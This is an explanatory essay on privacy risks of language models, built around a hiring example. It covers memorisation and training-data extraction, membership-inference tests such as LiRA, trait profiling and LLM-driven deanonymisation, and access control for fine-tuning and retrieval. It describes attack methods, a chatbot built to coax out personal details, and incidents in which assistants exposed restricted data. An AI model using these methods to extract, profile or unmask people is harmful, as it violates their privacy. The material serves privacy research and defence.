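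Cooper and colleagues also reject the opposite conclusion, that extraction is unreliable evidence because models complete text they were not trained on. They say the studies behind this conclusion did not remove near-copies of training data from the supposedly unseen text. Famous passages are quoted in many works, so when Cooper and colleagues used a recent *Hunger Games* novel as the unseen comparison for the first book in the series, they had to remove its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

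Cooper and colleagues tested whole books by comparing each one with a newer book by the same author. By this test, the open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and effectively none of a thriller called *Killer Instinct*. The probability above which a passage counted as memorised was between 10<sup>−27</sup> and 10<sup>−21</sup>, because the model gave unseen prose even lower probabilities. But a passage with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup> would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> tries to produce, which at a thousand tries a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be produced within 100,000 tries. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage extractably memorised only if it passes the comparison and could be produced in a realistic number of tries.

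The Harry Potter results very probably hold under this stricter standard. Ahmed and colleagues checked against only one unseen novel, by a different author, but they counted only passages of at least 100 words, and false matches had almost vanished at 37 words.

A dispute about fine-tuning is harder to settle. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported that fine-tuning brought back up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books from three companies' models, counting every matching run of five or more words. Cooper accepts that the longest runs, of hundreds of words, are genuine extraction, but objects to the 85–90% figure because five words is far below the usual minimum of 37 and the prompts may have revealed some of the wording. Liu and colleagues report two checks against unrelated books, which put the level expected by chance well below their results. But their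 breakdown supports part of the criticism. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and under 6% were in runs of 50 or more.

The employer starts from a model that someone else trained, and its own fine-tuning could make text from that earlier training easier to extract, including text about people who never applied for a job there.

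### Fine-tuned models and diffusion models

In an experiment from a hospital in Munich, Szep and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 26,306 discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared in the summaries but not in the plans the models learned to write. This is the closest experiment to the hiring example, in which a screening model reads a whole cover letter to learn a yes or a no.

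The leakage was real but uneven. Given the 50 tokens before a name, the smallest Llama model, with about a billion weights, produced the right name once before fine-tuning and once after. When the researchers also gave it the name's first letter, fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 91, but they covered 15 different names both before and after. A version with 8 billion weights did worse on this second test after fine-tuning than before.

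The researchers also counted every output that matched any name in the hospital's records. Fine-tuning a model with 3 billion weights raised that count from 945 to 4,803. The untuned model had never seen these private records, so its 945 matches must have been common German names. The increase is therefore better evidence of retention than the total.

How often a name appeared in the training data explained less than a quarter of the variation in which names the model revealed. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more. The model memorized names in document headers, which were frequent but irrelevant to the follow-up plans, only when the researchers made each training step about ten times as large.

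Companies often fine-tune by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Savine fine-tuned a model this way on reports of drug side effects and found that larger adapters memorised more, until the effect levelled off. In the hospital experiment, an adapter eight times as large did not produce more names in total, but it did produce more distinct ones. Choosing a small adapter may therefore help a little, but it does not look like reliable protection.

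Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order, while ordinary language models write from left to right. Luo and colleagues gave both types the text before a personal detail and found that diffusion models disclosed substantially less. They also found that diffusion models reproduced more training text word for word when they filled in fewer blanks at each step.

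Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, objected that this test ignores diffusion models' strength at using the text on both sides of a gap. When they split the same amount of context between the beginning and end of a passage, they extracted up to three times as many passages. They then considered someone who has a copy of the training data with the personal details blacked out. One diffusion model filled in 40.5% of the missing email addresses, against 35.9% for an ordinary model of similar size that saw only the preceding text. The ordinary model did better than the diffusion model when the researchers also used the text after the gap to choose among its guesses.

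These percentages come from models that the researchers had fine-tuned for five passes on the test data to ensure there was memorized text to find. They do not apply to the models as their developers released them. However, someone could realistically have a blacked-out copy. An employer might hand over redacted applications in a discrimination case, and a model trained on the originals could help a recipient fill in the gaps.

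### From famous novels to one person's record

A famous novel is close to the worst case for memorisation because it appears in the training data in many copies and countless quotations. Testers can also easily check the model's output against a published copy. A cover letter appears only once or twice, and hardly anyone has a copy to check against. Novels are therefore a poor guide to the case of the woman who applied to be a warehouse supervisor. Studies of personal data are a better guide, but their findings disagree.

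Subramani and colleagues took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from a public training dataset and gave models trained on it up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The largest model reproduced 19.6% of the email addresses exactly but only 3.3% of the ordinary US phone numbers. They do not report how often the models would guess details they had never seen. This matters for email addresses because many consist of a person's name and an employer's domain, which a model could guess.

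In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using other models and 32 languages. Their largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. Most of these successes came from prompts that gave the answer away, for instance by including the person's name or a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. When they excluded those cases, recovery fell to almost zero in every language.

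That objection to the higher figures is serious but may go too far. Email addresses usually appear near their owners' names, so the cases that Luo and colleagues set aside include many where the model may also have memorised the address, and their method cannot show whether it did. Comparing the results with those for addresses that were not in the training data but are equally easy to guess would be more informative.

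There is also evidence of leakage without any such clue. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes 5,000 replies from an open model, GPT-J-6B, to a prompt that named nobody. The replies contained an average, over three runs, of 374 different email addresses that appear in the emails of the energy company Enron, which are part of the model's training data. A few could be lucky guesses, since a model can learn how a company forms its addresses, but it is hard to believe that most of them are. However, addresses recur in many messages in a company's mail archive, so in this respect they are more like the novels than like a single letter.

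On this evidence, the chance that a recruiter would happen to see the woman's words in an answer is probably small. None of these studies used job applications, so nobody can quantify it. The chance rises if the employer stored several copies of her letter, if training made many passes over the data, or if the person asking already has part of the text. It would fall to zero if the model returned only a score, because a score contains no text. But the weight of −0.45 on cancer treatment would still lower the score of the next applicant who mentioned it.

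### Encrypting or deleting the applications

Encrypting or deleting the applications does not change the weights, because the training program has already calculated them from the decrypted text. If the employer erases the woman's application at her request, the weight on cancer treatment stays at −0.45, and a language model keeps whatever it has memorised of her letter. To remove its influence, the employer would have to train the model again without her application, or try one of the approximate methods known as unlearning. Whether the weights count as her personal data until then is a legal question.

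An employer that trained an adapter has only one quick way to remove what the model learned from a single application. It can delete the adapter and go back to the original model, which was not trained on any of the 10,000 applications. It would then also lose everything the model had learned from the other 9,999.

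## Testing who was in the training data, and profiling people from text

Someone who cannot get a model to reproduce a cover letter may still be able to tell whether the employer trained the model on it. Researchers call this membership inference. Records in the training data are members, and all others are non-members.

The tester usually has the record already and learns only that it was in the dataset, but that fact can itself be sensitive. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that sets drug doses for a particular disease. Anyone who learns that the developer trained it on a certain patient's record also learns that the patient probably has the disease. Membership in the employer's 10,000 applications shows only that someone once applied for a job there, which matters little to most people, though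 it might interest their boss at the time. Membership would reveal much more if the employer had trained a separate model on applications from people who asked for disability adjustments.

Testing whether a person's data is in a dataset began outside machine learning. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed how to tell whether a known person's DNA is in a mixture from many people, even if that person contributed less than 0.1% of it.

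### The membership game

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an adversary, here called the tester.

1. The challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin to decide whether to pick a random member or a fresh record from the same population.
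3. The tester receives the record, and may query the model and draw more records from the population.
4. The tester says "member" or "non-member" and wins if that is right.

Guessing is right half the time. Both kinds of record come from the same population, so any accuracy above half must come from the model.

Most tests rely on the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the recorded answer. Training raises that probability for the records it uses. In the hiring example, the model gave the woman's recorded rejection a probability of 0.61 if the employer trained on her application and 0.5 if it did not.

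A tester does not know in advance how confident a model should be about a record it was not trained on. Shokri and colleagues solved this with shadow models, which the tester trains to imitate the target model. Because the tester knows which records went into each shadow model, another model can learn to distinguish outputs for training records from outputs for other records. Shokri and colleagues tested this method on models they built with Google's and Amazon's machine-learning services from 10,000 retail records. Its median accuracy was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon. For a model of hospital stays in Texas, the median accuracy was over 70%.

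*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) reported surprisingly similar results from a much simpler rule, which calls a record a member of the training data if the model's error on it is below a fixed threshold. But a single threshold can mistake easy cases for members and miss members that are hard cases. A screening model may reject a forklift driver without a licence with near certainty, whether or not it trained on that application, and remain uncertain about an unusual applicant even after training on theirs.

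Carlini and colleagues therefore calibrate their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, separately for each record. The attack trains many shadow models (usually 256), half of them on data that includes the record. It converts each model's confidence *p* into log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which gives roughly bell-shaped distributions, and calculates the mean and spread separately for models trained with and without the record. It then queries the target model and calculates how much more likely its answer would be if it had been trained on the record than if it had not.

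For the woman's application, confidences of 0.61 and 0.5 become scores of 0.45 and 0. Suppose models that trained on her application have a mean score of 0.45, models that did not have a mean of 0, and the standard deviation is 0.2 in both groups. If the employer's model gives her rejection a probability of 0.61, that result is about 12 times as likely from a model that trained on her application as from one that did not. If it gives 0.52, the result is about five times as likely from a model that did not train on it as from one that did.

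The basic version needs only one query to the employer's model per person, because the tester trains the shadow models elsewhere. Capping each recruiter's queries would do little to stop someone curious about one applicant.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a tester has a list of 20,000 people, of whom 10,000 are members, meaning their data was in the training set. A test correctly flags 100 members (1%) and wrongly flags 10 non-members (0.1%), so 91% of the people it flags are members. Its average accuracy, the share of all 20,000 people that it classifies correctly, is only 50.45%, because it misses 9,900 members. Anyone who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the test hardly works, although it exposes 100 people with few mistakes.

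Now suppose that only 200 of the 20,000 are members. The same test flags about 2 members and 20 non-members, so only 9% of its flags are right. Yet its average accuracy has risen to 98.9%. (A test that flagged nobody would score 99%.)

Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in practice. On an image classifier, the simple threshold test had an accuracy of 60% with equal numbers of members and non-members. But only 48% of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members were members, while all of the 1% it rated least likely were non-members. The test could therefore identify some images that were not in the training data, but could not reliably identify those that were. They wrote that "privacy is not an average case metric" and recommended reporting how many members a test finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that rate, LiRA found 8.4% of members and the method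 of Shokri and colleagues found 0.3%, although their average accuracies were fairly close, at 63.8% and 59.6%.

A low false-positive rate is still not enough if members are rare. If a share *π* of the people tested are members, the share of flags that are right is

*π* × TPR / (*π* × TPR + (1 − *π*) × FPR)

where TPR is the share of members that the test flags and FPR is the share of non-members that it flags. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, warned that false alarms make these tests impractical, especially as most records in the world are non-members. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, re-tested LiRA on images and purchase records. They used standard measures against overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely), made the tester choose the threshold without seeing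 the target's training data, and assumed that at most 10% of the records were members. The share of correct flags often fell from nearly all to much less. The records that LiRA flagged at very low false-positive rates also changed a good deal from one training run to the next.

*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial fix, which adds to existing tests a limit on the expected share of flags that are wrong. This makes each flag more trustworthy but gives the tester no more evidence about any one person. The base rate also depends on who is running the test. A boss who already suspects that an employee applied elsewhere starts with much better odds than someone checking a list of 20,000 names.

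### Do the tests work on language models?

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) ran the main membership tests on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and found that the tests performed close to chance. Other papers had reported good results, and much of the dispute since then has been about whether those papers measured membership at all.

One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. The two groups differ in topics and wording, which breaks the rule that both should come from the same population. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested a classifier that used only the words in each article and never queried the language model. It identified 94.7% of the members with a 5% false-positive rate, far better than the best published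 test on that benchmark. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, found strong differences between members and non-members in all six datasets it checked.

Two benchmarks from 2026 try to remove the differences between members and non-members. Both measure results by AUC, the probability that a test gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses versions of the Pythia models saved partway through training. The members are texts the model had already been trained on, and the non-members are texts used later in training. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups were alike, and classifiers that saw only the text did no better than guessing. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, six published tests also did no better than guessing, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513.

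*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests for whether a text was in the training data of the open OLMo 2 models. It compared texts that were in the data with texts that were not, matched on quality, date and vocabulary. The best average AUC was 0.68. One of the simplest tests, which compares the model's error on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it, did as well as any. Much of the success came from curated maths problems. Deliberately mismatching the two groups moved AUCs by up to 0.42, more than the 0.18 by which the best average AUC exceeded guessing.

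Tests that use little compute may miss signs that a text was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion weights so that they could run LiRA properly. When a model made one pass through the amount of data usually recommended for its size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Less typical training could raise it, and one model reached 0.753 after a single pass through a smaller dataset of about a million texts. More passes also raised the AUC. A model that trained twice on half of the data had an AUC of 0.744, against 0.620 for one that trained once on all of it, and another model went from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

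Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores. Of these, 713 were in the training data, but even the easiest of them to extract would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. An attacker can therefore infer that a model trained on a text without having a practical way to extract it.

In the cleanest experiment so far, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, October 2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. For each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they flipped a coin to decide which document to add to the training data and which to leave out. They compared the resulting model with the developer's own version, which saw the same data in the same order apart from these insertions.

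Training left a clear trace, on average, of documents that the model saw only once. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner. But this trace seldom identified a particular document. Even with a comparison model that no outsider would have, the test had an AUC of 0.767 and found only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If half of the documents tested were members, 79% of the flagged documents would be members. If 5% were members, 17% of the flagged documents would be, and if 0.2% were, only 0.8% would be. Tests with no comparison model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance.

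With a separate threshold for each type of document, the test identified 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange but 5.5% of full scientific papers. Cover letters are also short and formulaic, so they may be as easy to identify as those posts, but that is a guess. Repetition also made papers easier to identify. The test found 79% of the papers that the model was trained on eight times, though this is a rough figure from about 100 pairs. This fits an earlier finding, which *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) cites, that detectors do little better than chance on text that appears only once.

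It is far easier to show that a developer used a collection of documents. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting the training, or 87 pairs when they used the publicly released earlier version of the model as the comparison. The method depends on having similar documents that the developer did not use. Training on scientific papers made the model better at predicting all such papers, and this general effect was larger than the effect of training on any one of them. When Banaei and colleagues compared Stack Exchange posts with 13 papers they had never added to the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

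These results all come from one small model, but they explain much of why the earlier papers disagreed. Training on a text once has an effect, but it is small compared with the ordinary differences between texts, and a badly chosen comparison group can easily hide it. Banaei and colleagues suggest that papers which report only AUC should describe their results as about collections. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) goes further and argues that accuracy and AUC do not measure memorisation risk in language models.

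The tests' weakness is a problem for anyone who wants to use one as evidence. Suppose the woman asks the employer to stop using her application and later suspects that the employer trained a new model on it. According to *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024), she would have to show that her test rarely gives a positive result for a model that did not train on her data. That is difficult because she cannot retrain the employer's model without her application. The paper allows three exceptions: planting a random string in the data beforehand, watermarking the data, and extracting the text itself.

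The employer's own model may be easier to test than a large general one because it trains on 10,000 applications instead of billions of documents, and fine-tuning can take 10 to 25 passes over the data, as it did in the Munich hospital experiment. But Jebreel and Sánchez found that starting from a pretrained model made LiRA weaker. Differential privacy can cap how well any such test works, while conventional controls can only limit who may query the model.

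### Guessing personal traits

A language model can also disclose things about people whose data was never in its training set. All it needs is something they wrote.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave the first thorough demonstration that language models can infer personal details from text. In one example, a commenter complains of getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. The comment does not name a city, and the model did not need to have seen it before.

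Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments, and labelled the profiles by hand for eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then had nine language models guess these traits from the comments. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). Staab and colleagues estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and worked 240 times as fast.

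The labels were informed guesses, since the researchers could not ask the users. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers, who could also see the names of the forums and use search engines. The researchers also chose the forums because people were likely to reveal something about themselves there, so an average person's posts would probably reveal less.

Removing obvious identifying details from text only partly prevented profiling. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that removed places, names, organisations, dates and numbers, but GPT-4 still identified the location 55% of the time, down from 86%. The tool worked best on the traits people found easiest to spot. For the hardest ones, accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, because the clues were in things like regional slang. Few models refused to infer personal traits. Google's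 PaLM 2 refused most often, at 10.7%, and many of its refusals seem to have been reactions to upsetting subject matter.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that used friendly conversation to steer users towards revealing their age, sex and location. It guessed these correctly 59.2% of the time, though other chatbots played the users.

*Position* (2025) describes a similar use of photographs, a social-media trend in April 2025 in which users uploaded pictures of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which often identified the place correctly. The paper also reports that, of the research papers it counted on privacy and language models, only 5.8% dealt with this kind of indirect inference.

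In the hiring example, the employer might delete the words "cancer treatment" from the woman's letter before a recruiter sees it. The recruiter could then paste the rest of the letter into a chatbot and ask why she had an eight-month gap. Health was not among the eight traits that Staab and colleagues tested, so we can't tell from their results how often the answer would be right. A wrong answer could also lead an employer to reject an applicant.

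### Linking anonymous accounts to people

Guessing people's traits from text becomes more serious if the guesses reveal their names. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues studied this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026). They took accounts on the technology forum Hacker News whose owners had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and tested whether language models could match the accounts to the LinkedIn profiles.

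In the first experiment, an AI agent with web search received descriptions of 338 people. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave up on nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. A person could have done the same work, and Lermen and colleagues say the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would recognise. But few people would pay an investigator to spend hours on a stranger's forum posts.

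For larger numbers of accounts, Lermen and colleagues used a four-step method. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, a search by similarity of meaning finds the most likely candidates, and a stronger model picks one or none. The method then reports the match only if its confidence score is high enough. The researchers looked for 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of reported matches were right, the method found 45.1% of the users. An older method, adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix's anonymous film ratings, found 0.1%.

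Those people had never tried to hide, so they were probably easier to find than someone who uses a pseudonym for a reason. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested harder cases. They split the accounts of Reddit users who discussed films, separating posts in the main film forum from posts in smaller ones, and kept only the film opinions. At 99% precision, the method matched 2.8% of users. People who wrote more were much easier to match. At 90% precision, the method matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film on both sides of the split and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

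They also ran the agent on real interviews with scientists about their use of AI. The AI company Anthropic had published 125 of these interviews, partly redacted to hide the scientists' identities. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. Lermen and colleagues judged nine of the names to be right, although they could not fully verify this.

The base-rate problem from membership inference also applies here, since most pseudonymous accounts have no match in any given list. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the method would still find 9% of those matches with 90% precision. This estimate looks fragile because it requires the method to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a match, and they tested only 5,000 such accounts. If the method wrongly matched one in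 10,000 of them, a test of that size would probably show no errors, but only about 8% of the reported matches would be right.

The results with a known match are harder to dismiss, and they are the ones that apply to a targeted search. A recruiter investigating the woman's gap would start with her name and résumé, and could look for an account like hers on a forum for cancer patients. The models in these experiments date from early 2026 or before, and more reasoning effort improved results at the strictest settings, so newer models would probably do better.

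This search leaks no training records, and it breaks no access rules because the employer gave the recruiter access to the résumé and the forum posts are public. It would work just as well if the employer had encrypted all 10,000 applications or had never trained a model.

Access control can slow down large-scale profiling. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can download posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. They are pessimistic about AI companies blocking the attack, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

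## Why a model does not keep the permissions of its sources

Anyone can read public forum posts, but a company has decided who may read each of its own files. Staff might expect those decisions to carry over to any AI system the company builds on the files, but that depends mostly on whether the company trains a model on the files or has the system look them up.

### What an access rule needs

An access rule links a user to an object the system can identify, such as a numbered file. Company file systems usually store these rules as an access control list (ACL), which names the people and groups who may open a document.

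Training does not leave a separate object in the model for each source, so there is nothing to attach a source's permissions to. In the simple scoring model, training on the record of a hired driver with a forklift licence raised the weight on that licence by 0.07. Suppose the next applicant also has the licence, the model gives that person a probability of 0.6, and the recorded decision is a rejection. The weight then changes by 0.1 × (0 − 0.6) × 1 = −0.06, which leaves it 0.01 above where it started. The employer could not hide the rejected application from some recruiters by locking part of that 0.01. After further training, adding 0.06 back would not undo the application's effect either, because the size of each later change depended on the weights at the time.

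The weight on cancer treatment is an exception because only one woman's letter affected it. In a language model, each training step adjusts nearly all the weights being trained, so a document's influence is not confined to a few of them. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes separating restricted knowledge from a model's general abilities without damaging the model as nearly impossible.

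The calculation also does not depend on who is asking. A model applies the same weights to a question whether it comes from the head of human resources (HR) or a new warehouse worker. Some large models use only part of their weights for each word, but the text determines which part.

### One personnel file, three readers and 500 users

Suppose an employer has 500 staff. A warehouse supervisor's personnel file contains a salary and a final written warning, and only three people in HR may open it. The employer fine-tunes an assistant on a folder that includes this file and lets all 500 staff use it. The 497 people who cannot open the file can now question a model trained on it.

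| Rule or safeguard | Effect on the stored file | Effect on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Only three people may read the file | Still works | None: all 500 staff can ask about it |
| Only logged-in staff may use company systems | Still works | Still works |
| Encryption | Protects the file from thieves | Protects the weights from thieves, but staff can read the answers |
| One of the three leaves HR and loses access | Takes effect at once | None: that person can still ask |
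| A log of who opened the file | Still works | Can record questions, but not which files influenced an answer |
| Deletion | Removes the file | None until the employer retrains the model |

The chance that a colleague gets the warning out of the assistant may be small, and depends on how much the model has memorised. But the file's access list no longer affects that chance.

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, give a similar example from Microsoft, where they work. If a company fine-tunes a model on its HR data, including pay policies, an employee outside HR who uses the model could learn those policies from its answers, even by accident. They write that fine-tuning across departments "flattens internal data silos". Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, warn that a company's access controls can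 "completely break down" when people with different permissions query one fine-tuned model.

FINOS's *Model memorization leaks sensitive data across sessions*, an entry in a finance-industry catalogue of threats, lists role-based access to data stores and model files among the relevant controls, along with measures applied to the model's outputs, such as detecting sensitive data.

### Giving the model the strictest access list

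Bhatt and colleagues propose applying ordinary access control to the model itself, so that a company may give a fine-tuned model to a user only if that user may read every document in the fine-tuning data. Under this rule, the employer could give its assistant to the three people in HR, or leave the personnel file out of the data and give the assistant to everyone. Assuming the original model contains only public information, the rule works because someone who may already read all the documents cannot get unauthorised information from a model trained on them.

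The cost is coverage. Suppose the employer has 10,000 documents. All 500 staff may read 6,000 of them, only the 200 warehouse staff may read another 3,000, and only the three people in HR may read the other 1,000. The employer could build any of these models:

- for all staff, 500 people and 6,000 documents, or 3,000,000 pairs of a person and a document
- for warehouse staff, 200 people and 9,000 documents, or 1,800,000 pairs
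- for HR, 3 people and 7,000 documents, or 21,000 pairs

If the administrator names a group, Bhatt and colleagues' method selects every document that the whole group may read. Otherwise it tries each distinct access list in turn. For each list, it finds all the documents open to everyone on it, then adds any other people who may read all of those documents. It picks the combination with the most pairs of person and document. Here that is the model for all staff, which is safe but omits every restricted document, and those documents may be why the employer wanted to fine-tune a model. A separate model for each person would avoid this problem, but Bhatt and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive.

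Microsoft sells a version of this method as Copilot Tuning, and its *Copilot Tuning overview* promises that tuned agents return only information that the user may access. But itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which reproduces a notice to administrators, says that the system takes a snapshot of the selected files for tuning, and that data loss prevention (DLP) policies, which can block software from processing confidential material, do not apply to the snapshot. The snapshot also does not update when the files change, so a company may have to retrain the model.

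Access lists also change. If one of the three people moves out of HR, the employer has to revoke that person's access to the model as well as to the files. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and that some lists will be wrong to begin with, but leave both for later work.

### Looking files up

A company can instead leave the files out of training and have the assistant fetch them when someone asks a question. The usual name for this is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). With a permission check, it works like this:

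1. A program splits the files into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It stores these in an index, along with each file's access list.
2. When someone asks a question, the program converts the question in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest.
3. It discards any passage from a file that the person asking may not open.
4. It puts the remaining passages in front of the question and sends everything to the model, which writes an answer.

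When someone asks whether the supervisor has had any warnings, the model receives the relevant passage only if that person is one of the three people in HR. It therefore cannot disclose the passage to anyone else. Each file still has its own access list, so removing a name or deleting the file takes effect as soon as the index is updated. Answering a question does not change the model's weights.

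Retrieval is the best reply to the claim that conventional controls do not help with AI. It lets those controls limit which documents reach each user through an assistant, much as they do in a file system, so an employer that wants to answer questions about personnel files should probably use it. Retrieval is a less complete answer for the résumé-screening model, which is meant to learn a general pattern from 10,000 decisions. Bhatt and colleagues also see retrieval as a complement to fine-tuning. They say fine-tuning gives a model specialist knowledge more effectively and can make each query cheaper.

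The permission check has to come before the model receives the text. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used about 16,000 documents from a simulated hospital system, with four job roles and four permission levels for each, and gave two small open models passages that included restricted details. With no permission rules, about 97% of the answers disclosed something the user was not supposed to see. When the researchers wrote the rules into the instructions, the figure fell to 9% for the Llama model and 42% for the Qwen model. Newer and larger models would probably follow such rules more reliably, but a check that removes the passage does not rely on the model to follow them.

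### Where retrieval still discloses too much

A permission check enforces whatever permissions are set, even if they are too broad. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents, is supposed to show people only what they already have permission to view. John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that people often have permission to view far more than anyone intended, because companies share sites with all staff, create public links and leave group memberships unreviewed for years. In the joke TikTok, an employee asks for help with her goals, and Copilot finds a restructuring plan that ends her job in February.

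Before assistants, an employee might have needed hours to find such a plan, and few would have bothered. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that companies built their permission systems assuming this effort would deter curious people, but AI agents do not get tired. He also said Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access. Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has an interest in this claim, but Microsoft itself calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders by the vendor CoreView, in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear that it would expose confidential data. To address the problem, companies have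 to do the tedious work of fixing the permissions themselves.

A stale index causes a different failure. If the index copies the access lists every night and the employer restricts a file at nine in the morning, the assistant may keep using the old list until the next copy. Similarly, on the public web, the security company Lasso found that Copilot could still reach data from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private, because Microsoft's search engine Bing had kept copies. According to the news report in the AI Incident Database, this affected more than 16,000 organisations. Lasso told Microsoft in November 2024, and Microsoft restricted public access to Bing's cache in January 2025. Checking permissions at the original source for every request would avoid the delay in updating them, but would make answers slower.

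An assistant may also have more authority than the person using it. Suppose it logs in to the file system under an account that can open every file. When a warehouse worker asks about the supervisor's warning, the file system checks the assistant's account and returns the file. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The file system can prevent this only if the assistant passes on the identity of the person asking and the file system checks that person's permissions too.

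This may have caused an incident at Asana, a project management software company. In May 2025 Asana introduced a server that let AI assistants query customers' data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect assistants to other software. On 4 June it discovered that a bug could show one organisation's data to users in another. UpGuard (2025) reports that no outside attack was involved, and that users could reach only the kinds of data their own permissions covered, such as projects and tasks. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* says this could include discussions and uploaded files. Adversa AI's *Asana AI Incident* describes a confused deputy bug, in which the server did not check again which organisation a user belonged to before returning a stored answer. Adversa AI is a security vendor, and its account of the cause is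 less certain than the exposure itself. According to SANS's *NewsBites*, Asana disabled the feature from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection to the server.

Correctly checking the permissions of the person asking may not be enough if other people will read the answer. Suppose an HR manager asks an assistant to draft a reply to the supervisor's colleague. The manager is allowed to read the personnel file, so the assistant may use it in the draft even if the colleague is not allowed to read it. Outsiders can also exploit this weakness by sending messages that influence what an assistant retrieves. Bhatt and colleagues want the system to check the permissions of everyone involved, and to use a document only if all of them are allowed to read it or the user explicitly agrees. This seems right, but it would make assistants less useful for writing to anyone outside the company, since they would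 often have to rely on a general model and public information.

Software faults can break rules that a company has set up correctly. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential, even though companies had set up DLP policies to prevent this (Office365ITPros, *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, 2026). Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and on 3 February Microsoft attributed it to a code error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February, and TechInformed reports that it had reached most affected customers by 20 February. Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations were affected.

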